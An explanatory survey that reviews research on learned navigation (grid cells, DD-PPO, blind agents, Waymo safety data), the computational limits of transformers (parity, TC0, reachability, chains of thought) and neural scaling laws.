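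In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position and found that learning to navigate mostly does not produce grid cells. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned the task, but only about 10 per cent of those had grid-like activity, even when a single such unit was enough to count.

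Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. None appeared when it gave two coordinates, or a distance and an angle. They appeared mainly with one kind of output unit, which responds at one place and is suppressed in a ring around it. The width the researchers chose for that response also set the grid's spacing. These outputs are meant to imitate place cells, neurons that can respond at up to 20 places, over areas of different sizes. When the researchers made the outputs more like real place cells, the grids disappeared.

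*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, describes later networks from several groups that formed grid cells while learning to track position. But these networks formed only one group of grid cells with a shared spacing, whereas the brain has several such groups, and none has reproduced the mechanism that neuroscientists propose for the brain.

Most of the networks tracked their position to within 10 cm without any grid cells, and these networks matter more to the question of a ceiling than the minority that had them. Banino and colleagues have good evidence that their own agent relied on its grid-like units, but other networks evidently do the same job with a different code. A network can match a brain at a task without copying its method, as Deep Blue did at chess.

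### Eighty years of practice in three days

By 2019 it was unclear whether learned navigation was better than the older approach of building a map and planning a route on it. Dmytro Mishkin and colleagues had compared the two after training agents for 5 million steps, and the older approach won. Manolis Savva and colleagues then trained agents for 75 million steps, and the learned agents won and were still improving. Wijmans and colleagues wanted to know where the improvement would stop.

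Their method, DD-PPO, spreads training over many chips. Each chip runs its own copies of the agent in different buildings, and the chips regularly pool what they have learned. Simulating a large house takes much longer than simulating a small flat, so when most of the chips have finished a round, the method cuts the slow ones short. With 64 chips, the researchers trained an agent for 2.5 billion steps, which would take a person 80 years at one step a second. The training took under three days, or about 180 days of work for a single chip.

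In buildings kept out of the training, the best agent stopped within 20 cm of the goal in 99.7 per cent of runs, with an SPL of 0.969. On a second set of new buildings it succeeded in 98 per cent of runs, with an SPL of 0.948. These scores are 3 to 5 per cent short of a perfect 1, which would require the shortest route every time, and the agent had no map. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that it had learned how homes and offices are usually laid out, and so could choose the door likely to lead the right way. Distance hardly affected its SPL, which was still about 0.95 on trips of 20 to 25 metres, the length of the Cart's course.

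This is one of the clearest demonstrations that more compute improves performance, but with diminishing returns. The agent reached 90 per cent of its peak performance after 100 million steps, which took one day on eight chips and cost about $173 by the researchers' estimate. At the same rate, the full run would cost about $3,900, so the last tenth of the performance took roughly 25 times as much training and money as the rest.

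More training data also helped. An agent trained on 72 buildings reached an SPL of 0.922, and adding 90 more buildings raised it to 0.956. Even badly scanned buildings with holes in the walls helped, probably because the variety made the agent more robust.

But the task was easier than it looks, because the simulated GPS and compass were never wrong. Without them, and with only colour images, the SPL was 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion, although the same compute nearly perfected the version with GPS and compass.

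### A map in a blind agent's memory

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied how agents without a map avoid getting lost. Their agents had no camera and could sense only how far they had moved and turned. They still reached the goal in 95 per cent of runs in new houses, about as often as an agent with a depth sensor, but took longer detours. Their SPL, which weights success by path efficiency, was 0.63, compared with 0.83 for the sighted agent. For comparison, the researchers also tested a simple program that headed for the goal and followed the wall after hitting one. Its SPL was only 0.46, even when it was told the better way to turn at every wall.

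The blind agents had learned to follow walls and to detect collisions without a collision sensor. A simple classifier using 10 of the 3,072 numbers in an agent's memory could identify with 96 per cent accuracy whether the last move had hit something. When the researchers wiped the memory at every step, success fell to almost zero. More training would be unlikely to help an agent with no memory, because its position and goal are the same after a collision as before, so it has no basis for choosing a different move. This is a limit on what networks without memory can represent, not on neural networks in general.

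The researchers then let an agent finish a trip, copied its memory into a second blind agent and sent that one on the same trip. The second agent took shortcuts across ground the first had never visited, and its SPL was 0.85. Part of that score came from its own training, since an agent with an empty memory scored only about 0.13 lower. The copied memory worked just as well for the return trip, which a list of moves would not have done.

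Another network drew the floor plan using only the agent's memory. Its drawings overlapped with the real free space by 32.5 per cent on average, against 12.5 per cent when it used the memory of an untrained agent. The drawings were rough, but nobody had rewarded the agent for forming a map. AI researchers call such an internal representation of a place, and of how actions change it, a world model.

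Two other results limit the conclusion. An agent trained in a single house always found its way there but failed in all other houses, so a high score in a familiar place is weak evidence of navigation skill. The researchers also found no conclusive evidence of maps in the memories of agents that could see. They suspect that sight allows easier strategies, in which case good navigation alone would not show that an agent has a map.

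### Named objects, spoken directions and real robots

People rarely give directions as "5 m north, 10 m east" outside a simulator. They ask for the fridge, or tell a visitor to go past the sofa and take the second door. A robot looking for a fridge has to recognise one and predict that it is more likely to be in the kitchen than in the bathroom.

Published scores for these tasks depend on how success is defined. Work on finding objects, such as *TriHelper* (2024), also reports success rates and SPL, and adds the agent's final distance from the goal. For following directions, stopping within 3 metres of the goal usually counts as success, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). That is 15 times the distance allowed for DD-PPO's agents, and in a small flat it could leave the agent in the next room. The survey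 also describes a looser score that counts a run as a success if the agent came close enough at any point. A big gap between the two scores means that the agent often reaches the goal without recognising it.

In 2022 Theophile Gervet and colleagues sent robots to find named objects in six real homes, to test whether success in simulation carried over. A single network that turned images directly into movements succeeded 77 per cent of the time in simulation but 23 per cent in the homes, because the real rooms didn't look enough like the simulated ones. Another system succeeded 90 per cent of the time in the homes. It used networks to recognise objects and decide where to explore, but it also drew an explicit map and planned its path with an ordinary program.

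The lack of GPS, which had looked like a barrier for one design in 2019, proved solvable. Also in 2022, Ruslan Partsey and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the agent's movement from its visual input. In a simulation with noisy sensors and no GPS, this raised the best success rate from 71 to 94 per cent. The gain came more from dividing the work between networks than from more training.

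### Driverless cars

The largest test of learned navigation is on public roads. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Its cars use other sensors as well as cameras. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says cameras "aren't enough" and calls a mix of sensors indispensable.

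The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The gap varies with the kind of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions over that distance, and Waymo had 15. The gap was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 169 expected for human drivers and 88 for Waymo.

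This is the company's own analysis, and its figures for human drivers rely on several estimates. They leave out motorways, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Police never hear of many minor crashes, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, although it thinks human crashes are probably more likely than its own to go unreported. That comparison also rests on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

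An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception, and Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, warns that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. The exact percentage is therefore open to argument, but an error seems unlikely to be large enough to reverse the finding that these cars crash less than people do in the cities where they operate.

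Moravec's 1988 verdict on computers' ability to perceive and move is no longer true for driving in those five areas. That doesn't mean the same system could drive anywhere, let alone cross a kitchen and load a dishwasher.

### The objection from experience

The strongest complaint against all these systems is how much practice they need. Waymo (2026) equates its first 220 million driverless miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, whereas a learner in Florida needs only 50 supervised hours. The table converts the practice into hours, assuming one step a second for DD-PPO and an average of 25 miles an hour for the cars.

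| Learner | Practice | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Learner driver in Florida | Supervised driving | 50 |
| Banino and colleagues' maze agent | 1 billion steps, 60 to the second | 4,600 |
| DD-PPO, to 90 per cent of its peak | 100 million steps | 28,000 |
| DD-PPO, full run | 2.5 billion steps | 690,000 |
| Waymo's cars | 271 million real miles | 11 million |

The last row doesn't show how much driving the cars needed to learn, because much of that distance was paid work by cars that could already drive well, and it leaves out the billions of miles they covered in simulation. The first row is just as misleading because it understates human experience. A 16-year-old has spent about 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and judging distances before touching a steering wheel, with a brain that evolution had prepared for it. DD-PPO started from random weights, and the 28,000 hours it took to learn to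 cross a building are not outlandish compared with a childhood.

The comparison still favors the teenager, who spent those 90,000 hours learning everything else as well. As Transformer puts it, a Waymo can drive a car but couldn't write the article. People also carry over far more from one skill to the next than machines do. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is among those who think machines will need a new design to learn this efficiently.

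None of these difficulties is a built-in ceiling. Performance in the building task kept rising with practice until it was nearly perfect, and the experiments that stalled did so because the networks lacked memory, accurate positions or realistic images, which researchers could supply. Practice takes time and money, but a company has to train a network only once because it can copy the finished weights into every car, whereas each human learner has to start again.

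The expense of gathering experience can still put a task out of reach. At 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a human driver would cover almost 5 million miles for each one. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take about a year to encounter one such crash, and many years to show that they were any safer than human drivers. Simulation helps only as far as it resembles real conditions, as Gervet's robots showed. Waymo can spread the expense over paying passengers. The makers of household robots have no such fleet, and a lack of practice may hold their robots back until they do or until networks can learn from less data.

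## What a transformer can compute, 2019 to 2026

The blind agents found their way because they carried a memory from one step to the next. A transformer has no such memory within a forward pass, and its number of layers is fixed regardless of input length. Since 2019, theorists have worked out what this design cannot compute. Parity and reachability are both hard for transformers, but for different reasons.

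### Attention and a fixed number of layers

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and adds further numbers that mark the token's position. From this list, every layer computes three more for each position: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the layer multiplies that position's query by the key of every position, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives each position a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

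weight of position j = e^(score of j) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all positions)

The position then receives the weighted average of all the values. Researchers call this operation attention. If three positions have scores of 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If their values are 1, 0 and 1, the weighted average is 0.79. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately, and the next layer starts.

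When all the scores are equal, attention produces a plain average. For the string 1011, the average is 0.75, the share of 1s, and multiplying by the length gives 3. One layer is therefore enough to count. Following a route is harder, because the choice of the second road depends on where the first one leads. Each layer allows one exchange of information between positions, so a model with 32 layers has 32 exchanges, whether the input has ten tokens or 100,000.

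### The influence of a single digit

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first proofs that transformers have limits. One of its two test problems was parity, which is whether a count is even or odd. Parity also comes up in logic, where the parity of the number of nots in a statement like "not not not A" determines whether it means A or its opposite.

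Hahn began with a simplified version called hard attention, in which a position takes only the value with the highest score. He proved that no transformer of this kind can compute parity at every length. On a long enough string, someone can fix a small share of the digits, say 10 per cent, so that they attract nearly all the attention. The answer then depends on at most c of the remaining digits, where c does not depend on the string's length. Changing one of the other remaining digits flips the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer must be wrong on one of the two strings.

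Real transformers use soft attention, the weighted average described above. In a string of 1,000 digits, changing one digit might move the share of 1s from 0.500 to 0.501. Hahn proved that even after all the layers, replacing one symbol changes the final numbers by at most a constant divided by n, the length of the input. An odd string and an even one may differ in a single digit, so the probabilities the network gives to "odd" and "even" draw closer together as strings get longer, and its loss approaches that of guessing. A recurrent network can avoid this, because the one bit it remembers flips completely at every 1.

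The result for soft attention limits how low a network's loss can go, but it doesn't rule out perfect accuracy. A network that always gives the right answer a probability of 50.1 per cent has almost the same loss as one that guesses, yet the answer it rates most probable is always right. Hahn explains that proving limits for soft attention as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry problems require.

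A transformer can represent parity. Merrill and Sabharwal show how to divide one small whole number by another and find the remainder in seven layers, and the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2 gives the string's parity. The main step works like a table look-up. Each position works out whether its own number is odd or even, and the network then directs attention to the position whose number equals the count of 1s. For example, 1011 has three 1s and position 3 is odd, so the string has odd parity. The method works at any length if attention can pick out exactly the right position and the network's numbers have enough digits.

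Transformers therefore have trouble with parity mainly because it is hard for them to learn, as Kövér and colleagues found. Hahn's bound may partly explain this. If one digit among thousands barely affects the output, training provides little signal that every digit matters.

### TC0 and what lies above it

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to describe what transformers can do on inputs of every length. A circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth is fixed and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1. AC0 is defined the same way as TC0, but without majority gates.

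Parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. Gamba's machine from the 1960s can compute it, and majority gates with some extra constant inputs can replace that machine's hidden units.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, place TC0 in a chain of classes, each contained in the next:

AC0 ⊂ TC0 ⊆ LOGSPACE ⊆ PTIME

LOGSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Minsky and Papert's robot works within this limit. PTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, but nobody has proved that LOGSPACE, or even PTIME, is larger than TC0.

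The central theorem is that a transformer which writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0, provided it has "log precision". This means that the number of bits in each of its internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, for example from 10 bits for 1,000 tokens to 20 bits for a million. In outline, the proof builds a circuit that does everything the transformer does:

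1. Fix the length of the input and write every number inside the transformer in bits.
2. Replace each operation with a small circuit of fixed depth. Majority gates are necessary here, because attention has to average n numbers.
3. Connect these circuits to form a layer, and then connect the layers. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too.

A transformer's power depends heavily on its numerical precision. If the number of bits is fixed for all input lengths, the transformer can no longer average evenly over very long inputs, and its power drops to AC0. Strictly speaking, no transformer on a real chip can compute parity at every length. But 32 bits can distinguish more than four billion values, which is all that log precision requires for an input of four billion tokens.

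The TC0 theorem rules out less than is sometimes claimed. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the things fixed-depth transformers cannot compute, but addition lies within TC0. A column receives a carry if some column to its right produces one and every column in between adds up to 9, which passes the carry along. A circuit can check all the columns at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report that a log-precision transformer can solve any problem in TC0 if its lists of numbers may grow longer with the input.

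Reachability, by contrast, is among the hardest problems in LOGSPACE, because a TC0 method for it would give TC0 methods for every other problem in that class. Most theorists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve reachability on maps of every size in one forward pass. Dubach's statement that "the ceiling is proved" is correct about the ceiling itself, but nobody has proved that reachability lies above it.

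### Doubling the distance

A fixed number of layers can still handle maps up to a certain size. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that size from a method that doubles the distance covered in each round. The method uses the rule that a traveller can get from town i to town j in at most 2m moves if some town k is at most m moves from both.

In this example, eight towns lie in a row, with a road from each to the next, and the question is whether town 8 can be reached from town 1. The table shows the facts that matter for this trip.

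| Round | Longest trip covered | Trips used |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 road | 1–2, 2–3 and so on to 7–8 |
| 1 | 2 roads | 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 |
| 2 | 4 roads | 1–5 through 3, 5–8 through 7 |
| 3 | 8 roads | 1–8 through 5 |

Three rounds are enough for a trip of seven roads, which would take seven steps one road at a time. In general the number of rounds is log₂ n, rounded up. The transformer runs each round in two layers. In the first, it checks every combination of i, k and j at the same time, and in the second it records which pairs are now connected. It needs 18 more layers, mainly to work out which towns each token stands for. After allowing for the rounding, a transformer with d layers can therefore handle every map of up to

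n = 2^((d − 20)/2)

towns. With 40 layers that is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 towns, and with 80 layers it is 2³⁰, or about a billion. Every two extra layers double the size of the map. The formula is slightly too cautious when the number of towns is an exact power of two, and for this reason 32 layers are enough for 128 towns although the formula gives only 64.

Besides depth, the transformer needs a blank token for every combination of three towns, on top of the n² tokens that describe a map of n towns. For 1,024 towns that comes to more than a billion blank tokens, and for a billion towns to about 10²⁷. A model that accepts 256,000 tokens, the example Kolaitis and Sengupta give of a real model's limit, could fit a map of only 63 towns. With this method, the token limit restricts the size of the map long before the number of layers does. A method that needs fewer tokens may exist, but the theorem doesn't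 provide one.

Making the lists of numbers longer is no substitute for depth. A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 unless its width grows faster than any fixed power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers to track five objects through a series of shuffles, another task that theorists believe to be outside TC0. They used 100 million training sequences and counted how many shuffles each network could follow with at least 95 per cent accuracy. For the best network of each size, the results closely fitted two formulas:

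layers = 4.8 × log₂(shuffles) − 15.8

shuffles = 7.2 × log₂(width) − 41.7

The first applies to networks with a width of 512 and implies that one with 24 layers can follow about 313 shuffles. The second applies to networks with six layers and implies that doubling the width adds only about seven shuffles, so a six-layer network would need a width of roughly 700 trillion to follow as many. Spending money on width rather than depth would therefore bring almost no improvement on this task.

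### Short training strings, long test strings

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether such theoretical limits hold for trained networks. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. A network that had learned a shortcut instead of the right method should do poorly on the longer strings.

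Their Cycle Navigation task uses a ring of five positions. The traveller starts at 0 and at each step stays, moves forward or moves back, and the network must output the final position. For stay, forward, stay, back, forward, forward, the answer is 2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the longer strings for the best network of each type, trained from ten starting points and with various settings.

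| Task | Transformer | Recurrent network | Recurrent network with a memory tape | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle Navigation | 61.9 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Parity | 52.0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Reversing a string | 62.3 | 62.0 | 100 | 50 |
| Adding binary numbers | 54.3 | 50.3 | 100 | 50 |
| Sorting | 91.9 | 27.9 | 70.7 | 20 |

The recurrent network did better on the first two tasks because they only require it to update one small fact at each step. On tasks that require it to store a whole string, it did little better than guessing until the researchers gave it a tape to write on.

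The TC0 bound does not explain the transformer's score on Cycle Navigation, because the task lies within TC0. The order of the moves makes no difference on a ring, so the answer is the remainder when the number of forward moves minus the number of backward moves is divided by 5. Like parity, this only requires counting. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the position markers caused the score. When a transformer is trained on strings of 40 symbols, the marker for position 150 does not appear in training. In a transformer trained to reverse strings, they found that the first layer responded similarly to strings of 40 and 50 symbols, but completely differently to strings of 150.

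Delétang and colleagues suggest that this might be a hard limit on scaling, because an endless supply of fresh training strings did not help. Their evidence does not establish this, because their transformers had five layers and a width of 64 and could not write intermediate steps, while the recurrent networks took one step per symbol. The researchers also note that suitable weights may exist and that their training did not find them.

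### Writing the steps down

A transformer that writes a chain of thought isn't limited to a fixed number of steps. For parity, it can write down the single bit of the left-to-right method after each digit. Each new bit depends only on the previous bit and the next digit, so the transformer can easily compute it in one forward pass. In effect, the written text gives the transformer the memory that a recurrent network has.

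How much this adds depends on how much the model may write. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main theorems, which rest on slightly different simplifications of attention but all assume log precision:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything a computer can do in about n steps, but nothing that needs more than about n² |
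| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

The last row is the strongest answer to the claim that transformers have a built-in ceiling on logic. In the proof, the transformer records each step of the Turing machine: its state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The transformer has no tape to look at, but it can work out from this record which symbol is now under the machine's head.

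Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes 1 and moves right, writes 0 and moves right, then writes 1 and moves left. The moves (+1, +1, −1) add up to 1, so it is now at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote 0, so it now reads 0. Attention can add up the moves, find that step and copy the symbol. Siegelmann and Sontag's network had to hold the whole tape in numbers of unlimited precision, but here the tape is in the text, and the precision of the numbers inside the network need only grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

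Writing out intermediate steps takes time. Yuan and colleagues cite a theorem that a transformer can imitate any circuit by writing about one step per gate. Each step takes a full forward pass, which can't start until the previous one has finished. Attention also has to go back over everything written so far. For a chain of 10,000 tokens, that requires about 50 million query-key comparisons per attention head in every layer.

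Solving reachability on a map of 1,024 towns by listing the reachable towns may require checking about a million pairs. A model that wrote one token for each check would need about a million forward passes. Merrill and Sabharwal's 40-layer transformer needs only one pass, but it also needs a billion blank tokens. Writing roughly log n steps doesn't help, because the transformer stays within TC0, but adding roughly log n layers is enough to solve the problem.

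### Which methods training finds

All these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. Ye and colleagues, whose transformers learned reachability only after they removed the maps that were too hard from the training data, also explain why this mattered so much. They proved an exact limit for a simplified transformer with no negative weights and no written steps. With L layers, it can handle every map whose shortest paths are all at most 3ᴸ roads long, but it fails on some map with a shortest path one road longer. The limit is therefore 9 roads for two layers and 27 for three. The distance triples with each layer because attention multiplies queries, keys and values together, and each of the three can carry the information one stretch further.

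Ye and colleagues then showed that the weights divide into two parts. One combines information only between neighbouring points, which amounts to the correct method. The other only counts each point's roads, which produces the shortcut of linking busy points. In one training run of 10,000 steps, both parts grew for about the first 200, because either can get the easy pairs right. After that, the maps determined which part dominated. Maps in separate pieces weakened the shortcut, because it connected busy points in different pieces. Connected maps with paths longer than the limit strengthened it, because the correct method could not reach that far.

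The networks tolerated a few maps beyond the limit, but maps that were too easy also hindered learning. A one-layer network can handle paths of three roads, but it did not learn to do so when trained on paths of at most two. Adding layers without changing the maps did not help in the experiments either. Larger networks therefore won't necessarily learn the correct method, and which training data is useful depends on the network's size.

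In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) examined whether transformers that use chains of thought can learn from short examples and then get longer ones right. They proved that if a transformer writes its steps in a fixed, finite set of symbols, this can be guaranteed only for problems in TC0. On any problem outside TC0, it will keep failing at some longer lengths, however long the training examples get. Long chains of thought therefore make transformers much more powerful in principle, but under these conditions training can't reliably produce that power.

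The obstacle is looking things up. To follow a Turing machine, the model has to find the latest symbol in a particular cell, and on a tape of 0s and 1s all the cells look alike. It has to rely on their positions, and what it learned about positions may not carry over to longer texts. Kraus and colleagues get round this with two changes:

- Every cell gets its own label, a token that appears nowhere else on the tape. Longer tapes need more labels, so the set of symbols has to grow.
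- The model writes down only changes, such as "0 to 1". If a cell has changed from 0 to 1 three times and from 1 to 0 twice, it must now contain 1, and the model can work this out by counting without finding the latest entry.

They proved that, with both changes, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine and remain correct at lengths greater than those it was trained on. The number of steps the transformer writes grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

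Parity needs no labels, because it lies within TC0, but the form of the steps still matters. In the format that works, the model alternates "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101 it writes four words, and the last is "odd". The model only has to compare the number of words it has written with the number of 1s, and doesn't need to find its place in the string.

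Both proofs assume an ideal learner that considers every example up to a certain length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. Ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find that transformer, so Kraus and colleagues also trained small transformers, with six layers and 25 million parameters, on inputs of up to 30 symbols. On parity, the counting format still worked at 60 symbols, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. On tracking five shuffled objects, labels alone kept the network accurate up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved it further. These results support the theory, but they extend only to about twice the training length, while the theory covers inputs of any length.

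The need for ever more labels is less of an obstacle in practice, because a real model accepts only a limited number of tokens and half that many labels would be enough. A model limited to 256,000 tokens would need no more than 128,000 labels.

### Finite models and the "deterministic horizon"

That limit on length also restricts what the theorems imply about any real model. A model that accepts at most 256,000 tokens can receive only a finite number of different inputs. Every yes-or-no problem on a finite set of inputs lies within TC0, because a circuit can have all the answers built in. The TC0 theorem therefore can't be used to identify an input that a particular model will get wrong, or the length at which its mistakes will begin. It also concerns only perfect performance, so a model could still be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist,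 but not that any model on sale has them.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a figure for the limit. Twelve language models were given puzzles that required finding a series of moves to turn one arrangement of objects into another. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of the puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34 per cent of those that needed 30, and less than 10 per cent of those that needed more than 50. For all twelve models, accuracy fell below one half between 19 and 31 moves, a point the paper calls the deterministic horizon. Models that could call an ordinary program solved 76 to 94 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 17 to 42 per cent for models that relied on chains of thought.

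Guo (2026) makes a much stronger claim in a doctoral thesis with the same main title. Guo describes the horizon as a ceiling "set by architecture alone" and adds that "no amount of training moves it".

The paper's own mathematics does not support this. It derives a limit on how much information attention can carry, but for GPT-4o the limit comes to about 18,000 bits. Keeping track of 16 objects takes 44. Guo and colleagues accept that this limit has no effect on their puzzles. They turn instead to a formula in which the chance of a mistake rises with every step. Their figures for GPT-4o amount to

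chance of no mistake in m steps ≤ e^(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

This gives 50 per cent at 22 steps and also matches the scores at 10, 30 and 50 moves. But they chose the numbers to fit such scores, and they say that a rigorous link between the formula and the limit on attention is still an open problem. Without that link, the horizon only measures how often a model makes errors. If both error terms were ten times smaller, the 50 per cent point would move from 22 steps to about 99.

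Guo and colleagues' main evidence that training can't reduce the errors is a single experiment, in which further training on solutions of the ideal length raised a model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. That is weak support for a claim about every possible kind of training. Longer puzzles also make the model search among more possible moves as well as keep track of the objects, so a failure at 30 moves could come from the search or the tracking.

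Merrill and Sabharwal's shuffling networks are the best counter-example. By their formula, a network with 24 layers can follow about 313 shuffles with at least 95 per cent accuracy, without writing out intermediate steps. That is ten times the upper end of the supposed horizon. Their task was easier, with five objects instead of 16 and no search for the right moves, but it still required exact tracking of a changing arrangement, which the horizon is supposed to limit. The networks could do this because the researchers had trained them to.

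## What more compute and money have bought, 2019 to 2026

Merrill and Sabharwal trained their networks for a single task. AI companies instead train ever larger networks on more and more text of every kind, and expect reasoning and many other skills to improve without separate training for each. They have now spent enough to show roughly how much networks improve with more compute, and what that compute costs.

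### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning research, reviewed 70 years of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. He names search, which Deep Blue used, and learning as the two such methods.

Sutton describes the same pattern in four fields. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Later, someone overtakes them by using search or learning on far bigger computers. Chess researchers who had encoded human knowledge of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue won by brute-force search, and the same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that contained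 knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced programs that searched for edges. He thinks researchers keep making the mistake because computing power hardly changes during a single project, so adding knowledge looks like the only way to make progress.

In all four of Sutton's examples, the approach that used more computation won. Navigation is a partial exception, since the robots that did best in Gervet's tests in six real homes combined networks with an explicit map and an ordinary planning program. Sutton accepts that vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as sharing weights across an image. His lesson is good advice about what to bet on over decades, but we can't use it to predict which abilities will arrive or what they will cost.

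In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen made a bolder claim, the "strong" scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. GPT-3 had just appeared, with 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, though nobody had designed it to. Gwern attributed a "weak" version of the hypothesis to DeepMind, which he thought expected to copy the brain module by module. Each module would improve with size, but somebody would have to invent it first.

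The case for the strong version is that a network trained to predict text first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar. Its remaining errors are about meaning, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt, and it would have to get such things right to predict text as well as people do. Gwern admits that this argument alone had never convinced him, because the necessary text might not exist, or the network might fill up with memorised facts and never learn to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3 kept improving at the rate OpenAI expected from its results with smaller models.

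### The scaling laws

That expectation came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how the loss falls as training grows. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30.

They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed smooth curves called power laws. For compute C, spent in the best way, the curve is

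L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

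L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for a network that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data.

Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind tested their advice with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives

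1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. Each parameter needs a multiplication and an addition per token on the way forward, and the backward pass of backpropagation costs twice as much again. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data therefore cost a hundred times the compute, and the formula then gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814

The typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 14 to 16 per cent. A further hundredfold increase would bring only half as much improvement.

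With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the network 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that part of the difference arose because Kaplan's group did not count the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Those parameters make up much of a small network.

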